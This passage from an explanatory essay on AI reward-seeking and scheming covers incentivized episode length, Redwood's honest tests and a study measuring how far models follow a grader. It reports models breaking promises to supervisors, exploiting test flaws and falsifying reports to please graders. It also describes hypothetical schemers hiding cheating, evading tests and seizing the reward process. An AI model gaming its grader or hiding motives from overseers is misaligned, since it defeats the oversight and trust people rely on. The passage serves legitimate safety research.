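Judging on the day favours all three undesirable motives over doing the task well. It also favours an agent that polishes its plans out of habit, without thinking about the manager. When judgement comes after a month, that habit earns only 0.3, so honest work has a large advantage over polish. But an agent that plans for the late judgement can still do better than an honest one. Late judgement therefore removes some bad habits but makes anticipating the grading more valuable.

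As with the lies Cundy and Gleave studied, enough checking earns honesty a higher score than deception. If the manager catches more than one in nine altered reports and scores those 0, every motive in the table leads to the sound plan. That is good for the grocer, but the agent's score no longer shows which motive led it to behave well.

Looking good and getting reward call for different actions if the agent can alter its recorded score. If training used that record, an agent that seeks reward would change it even if its plan looked terrible to everyone, while an agent that only wants to look good would have no reason to.

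Redwood Research discusses *honest tests* as a way to separate reward-seeking from influence-seeking. In one version, developers openly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should accept, even though it knows the developers may retrain it afterwards. A model that wants influence after the episode should refuse, because it could lose that influence by accepting. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model may reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it.

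If developers keep changing the training until a model passes tests like this, they may remove the motives that are easy to notice and leave those that are better hidden. For example, a reward-seeker might simply learn to distrust honest tests.

### How far ahead training reaches

When the manager waits a month, anything the plan causes during that month can affect the score. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the term *incentivized episode* for the span of consequences that training directly rewards or punishes. If an agent acts on 1 March and its update depends on the results up to 1 April, training discourages the agent from ignoring what happens in between. A reward-seeking agent also has an incentive to help with an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would pay off within the month, whereas with a five-minute episode it would have to pay off within five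 minutes.

But a month-long episode does not directly train an agent to care about the distant future. Carlsmith points out that no update can depend on the state of distant galaxies in five trillion years. A model that gave up reward during the episode for the sake of those galaxies would score worse than one that did not. A model with such a distant goal can still score well if it earns reward now because it expects this to help it pursue that goal later.

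The same limit follows from the update formula. Two plans that differ only in their effects after 1 April earn the same average score, so the basic update favours neither, however long the episode is.

Training can still change how a model treats consequences outside the episode, because the same computations may handle consequences inside and outside it. An agent that practises month-long projects should get better at predicting distant consequences and more used to considering them, including those that come after the episode ends. Carlsmith thinks that long episodes therefore make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. Carlsmith also suspects that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but calls this intuition hazy and does not know how to justify it.

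Delay lengthens the incentivized episode only if events during the delay can affect the score. Suppose a trainer seals the record of an episode on 1 March and scores it on 1 April. If nothing the agent set in motion can influence the record or the trainer in between, the incentivized episode ends on 1 March. If the trainer also considers what has happened since, the episode lasts until 1 April. If the trainer can revise the score later, as Cotra expected, the episode lasts until the last possible revision.

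The length of an episode can also be hard to tell from the records. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may be smaller or larger than one transcript. If a model finishes a task and then gets a separate reward for reporting its own mistakes, the report is a separate episode. If many copies of a model work on one project and share a single score, all their work is one episode. Redwood thinks the size of an episode affects how dangerous a reward-seeker would be. An agent that expects its score after building one piece of software has little time to gain control of anything, much less than an agent that regards its whole period of use as one episode.

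Waiting for the result is impractical for very long tasks. To train an agent to raise a company's profit over a year, a developer would have to wait a year for each score. Carlsmith suggests that developers might instead reward actions that seem likely to raise the profit, much as MONA shortens the span by replacing later rewards with an overseer's forecast. This could produce an agent that cares about next year's profit, even though no update depended on that profit, or one that only tries to impress the person making the forecast.

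Scoring plans by forecast can also give the developer less control over which long-term goal the agent learns. An overseer may be able to tell that a plan will probably make money over three years, but not that it will also cause serious pollution. That plan may then get the same score as a profitable plan that does no such harm, whereas scores based on what actually happened could differ.

### Measuring how much a model cares about its grader

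In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to distinguish models that behave well because developers want it from models that behave well because a grader rewards it. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

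Stating a preference in the prompt would be a poor way to do this, because a capable model may not believe it or suspect a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Instead of relying on the prompt, the researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, written as if the preference were a fact. They described what people or graders preferred but left out how AI models responded, so that a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

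The main experiments used harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to write text in single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred double quotes and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The basic measure is:

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

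Putting the grader's preferences in conflict with the users' avoids ambiguity about whom the model is trying to please. If a model learned only that the grader liked double quotes, it might infer that users liked them too, and use them to please the users.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They had trained one version to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

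They then tested four checkpoints, saved at different stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model to be more capable. These checkpoints had no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether its rival was the users, the leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these rivals against each other instead, the gap changed comparatively little, so a general improvement in absorbing documents would not easily explain the result. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

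A similar experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
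|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so most of the difference came from copies that became honest when they believed the grader wanted it. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in another test, which pressured the model to falsify a report to regulators.

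The method also detected training that encouraged cheating. When outside researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in tests, its average grader gap for one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the same gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. According to the project's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), this smaller rise matches the trainers' view that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

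Some models also show awareness of grading without such documents. The summary describes a case in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour to please one.

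These measurements count against the view that rewards only build task habits that never refer to the grader. They do not refute Turner's narrower claim that reward will not become a model's main goal. A model might follow the grader because it values reward, because it wants to avoid retraining, or because it takes the grader as a guide to doing well. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count seeking reward as a means and seeking it as an end together.

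The measurements also don't show what late judgement does, because the experiments compared early and late stages of training, not early and late rewards. To test the effect of delay, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, vary only how long consequences could affect the score, and measure the grader gap in each copy. They would also need a test for motives that extend beyond the episode.

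### Within the episode or beyond it

The case for motives that end with the episode is strongest when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model cheats on a task and can then earn a separate reward for honestly reporting whether it cheated. A model that cares only about the current reward should confess, because that earns the reward. A model that cares about rewards in future episodes might hide the cheating so that developers don't fix the flaw, and would then lose the reward for honesty. Similarly, if several copies of a model work on one program but each gets a score for its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help the others will score worse.

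Redwood Research applies the same reasoning to models that monitor each other. A monitor motivated only by reward for its own reports has little reason to protect another copy of itself, at least while developers can recognise the bad behaviour it reports. Redwood also argues that scheming requires an extra step of reasoning, that reward is worth seeking only because it serves some further goal. If that step never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear.

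In many current training runs, however, episodes hardly interact. A model that cares about future rewards therefore gives up little reward by doing so, and training may not remove that motive. Models may also start with a concept of themselves that includes all their copies, because people usually write about an AI model by name rather than about one copy handling one conversation. A model that starts to seek reward might then seek it for every copy.

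Even when training penalises such a motive, a capable model could hide it. It would confess, do its own share of the work and collect the reward, so training would not change its goals. To do this, the model must understand training well and make few mistakes, so it is less plausible for weaker models. Testing by developers could also favour hidden long-term motives, because a model that doesn't care what happens after the episode has no reason to hide its motives.

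Some people add a counting argument, which depends on the unproven assumption that training is about equally likely to produce each possible goal. They argue that almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to seek reward for now, so there are many more ways to be a schemer than to be a simple reward-seeker.

Motives may also change after training. If models keep notes, share memories or reflect on their goals, even a weak long-term goal could spread, because a model that has one has a reason to pass it on, while a model whose motive ends with the current episode does not. Redwood Research therefore expects long-term goals to have some advantage over time, though this is a prediction and not an experimental result.

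On balance, the arguments favour motives limited to the episode for models that cannot reliably hide their aims, especially if their training episodes interact. This is less reassuring the later judgement comes. A model that seeks only the current reward has little use for power over its overseers in a five-minute episode, but in a month-long one it may have time to gain their trust, change what they see and influence the final score. Carlsmith notes that such a model would look more and more like a schemer as its episodes got longer, even if it cared about nothing after they ended.
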